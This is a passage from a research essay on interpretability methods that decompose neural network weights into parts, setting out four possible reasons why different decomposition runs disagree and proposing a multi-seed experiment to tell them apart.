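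Loose enforcement can also let the symmetries back in. If the query and key parts of an attention head rotate slightly in the same way, they still work together but no longer match the original weights, and the remainder makes up the difference. An adversary can expose this by restoring the remainder in only one of the two matrices, which pairs, for example, rotated keys with the original queries. Vigouroux and Sharkey suspect that some of this drift survives training, since the write directions of the query and key parts were consistently the least reproducible.

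The transcoder scores also suggest that loose objectives contribute to disagreement, because matching internal vectors raised agreement from 0.44 to 0.81. When Cao and colleagues added an internal target to VPD, its parts became slightly easier to interpret in all three models they tested. In two of the models, however, removing those parts was still no more targeted in its effects than removing random parts. In Qwen-3-8B, the ratio of this targeting to the random baseline was between 0.9 and 1.1. These results do not show whether the internal target makes runs more alike, because they concern the parts' usefulness.

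**Real multiplicity.** Finally, there may be many decompositions that are equally good by any reasonable standard, as Bushnaq and colleagues suspect. The different splits of an identity matrix are a harmless example, because the pieces of each split add up to the same matrix. A more serious example would be two decompositions of the same network that both resist a strong adversary and still differ after clustering. The published scores do not provide one, because they show only that the runs differ, which all four causes predict.

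### An experiment to separate them

The first step would be to decompose one network with ten or more seeds and record each run's parts, losses and robustness. The number of runs matters because an average can hide a mixture of stable and unstable parts, as it did with the autoencoders.

The comparison should then use what the parts read from real data. Researchers could replace the cosine between v and v′ with the correlation between v·x and v′·x over the activations x that reach the matrix. In the earlier example with a sixth input that is always zero, one part reads only input 1 and the other reads inputs 1 and 6 equally. Their cosine is 0.71, but their readings are identical, so the correlation is 1. Bushnaq and colleagues already use a related weighting to compare attention heads, because a network does not use all directions equally. Clustering the parts, or comparing the subspaces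 spanned by parts that are active together, would remove the harmless ambiguity of higher-rank mechanisms.

Researchers could then train the runs for longer and test them with an adversary stronger than the one used in training. The four causes predict different results:

| Cause | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Poor optimisation | The runs with the lowest losses agree best, and longer training raises agreement |
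| Inert directions | Agreement is high when the score uses the parts' readings on real data |
| Loose objectives | Runs with equally low losses differ, but stricter tests reject some of them and the rest agree |
| Real multiplicity | Runs with equally low losses pass the stricter tests and still differ |

Several causes can operate at once, so it would be useful to measure how much each step raises the score. The last two rows also depend on which tests researchers are willing to impose, since a stricter test might always eliminate another alternative. It would therefore help to run the same experiment on a hand-built network, where the right parts are known and a test that rejects them is too strict.

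Full decompositions need a lot of computation, which makes repeating them difficult. Targeted decomposition could make the first attempts practical. Vigouroux and Sharkey's decomposition for CSS used about 7% of the computation of the full one and found 1,638 parts. That is enough parts to study how agreement varies among them, and CSS is a far broader target than two prompts.
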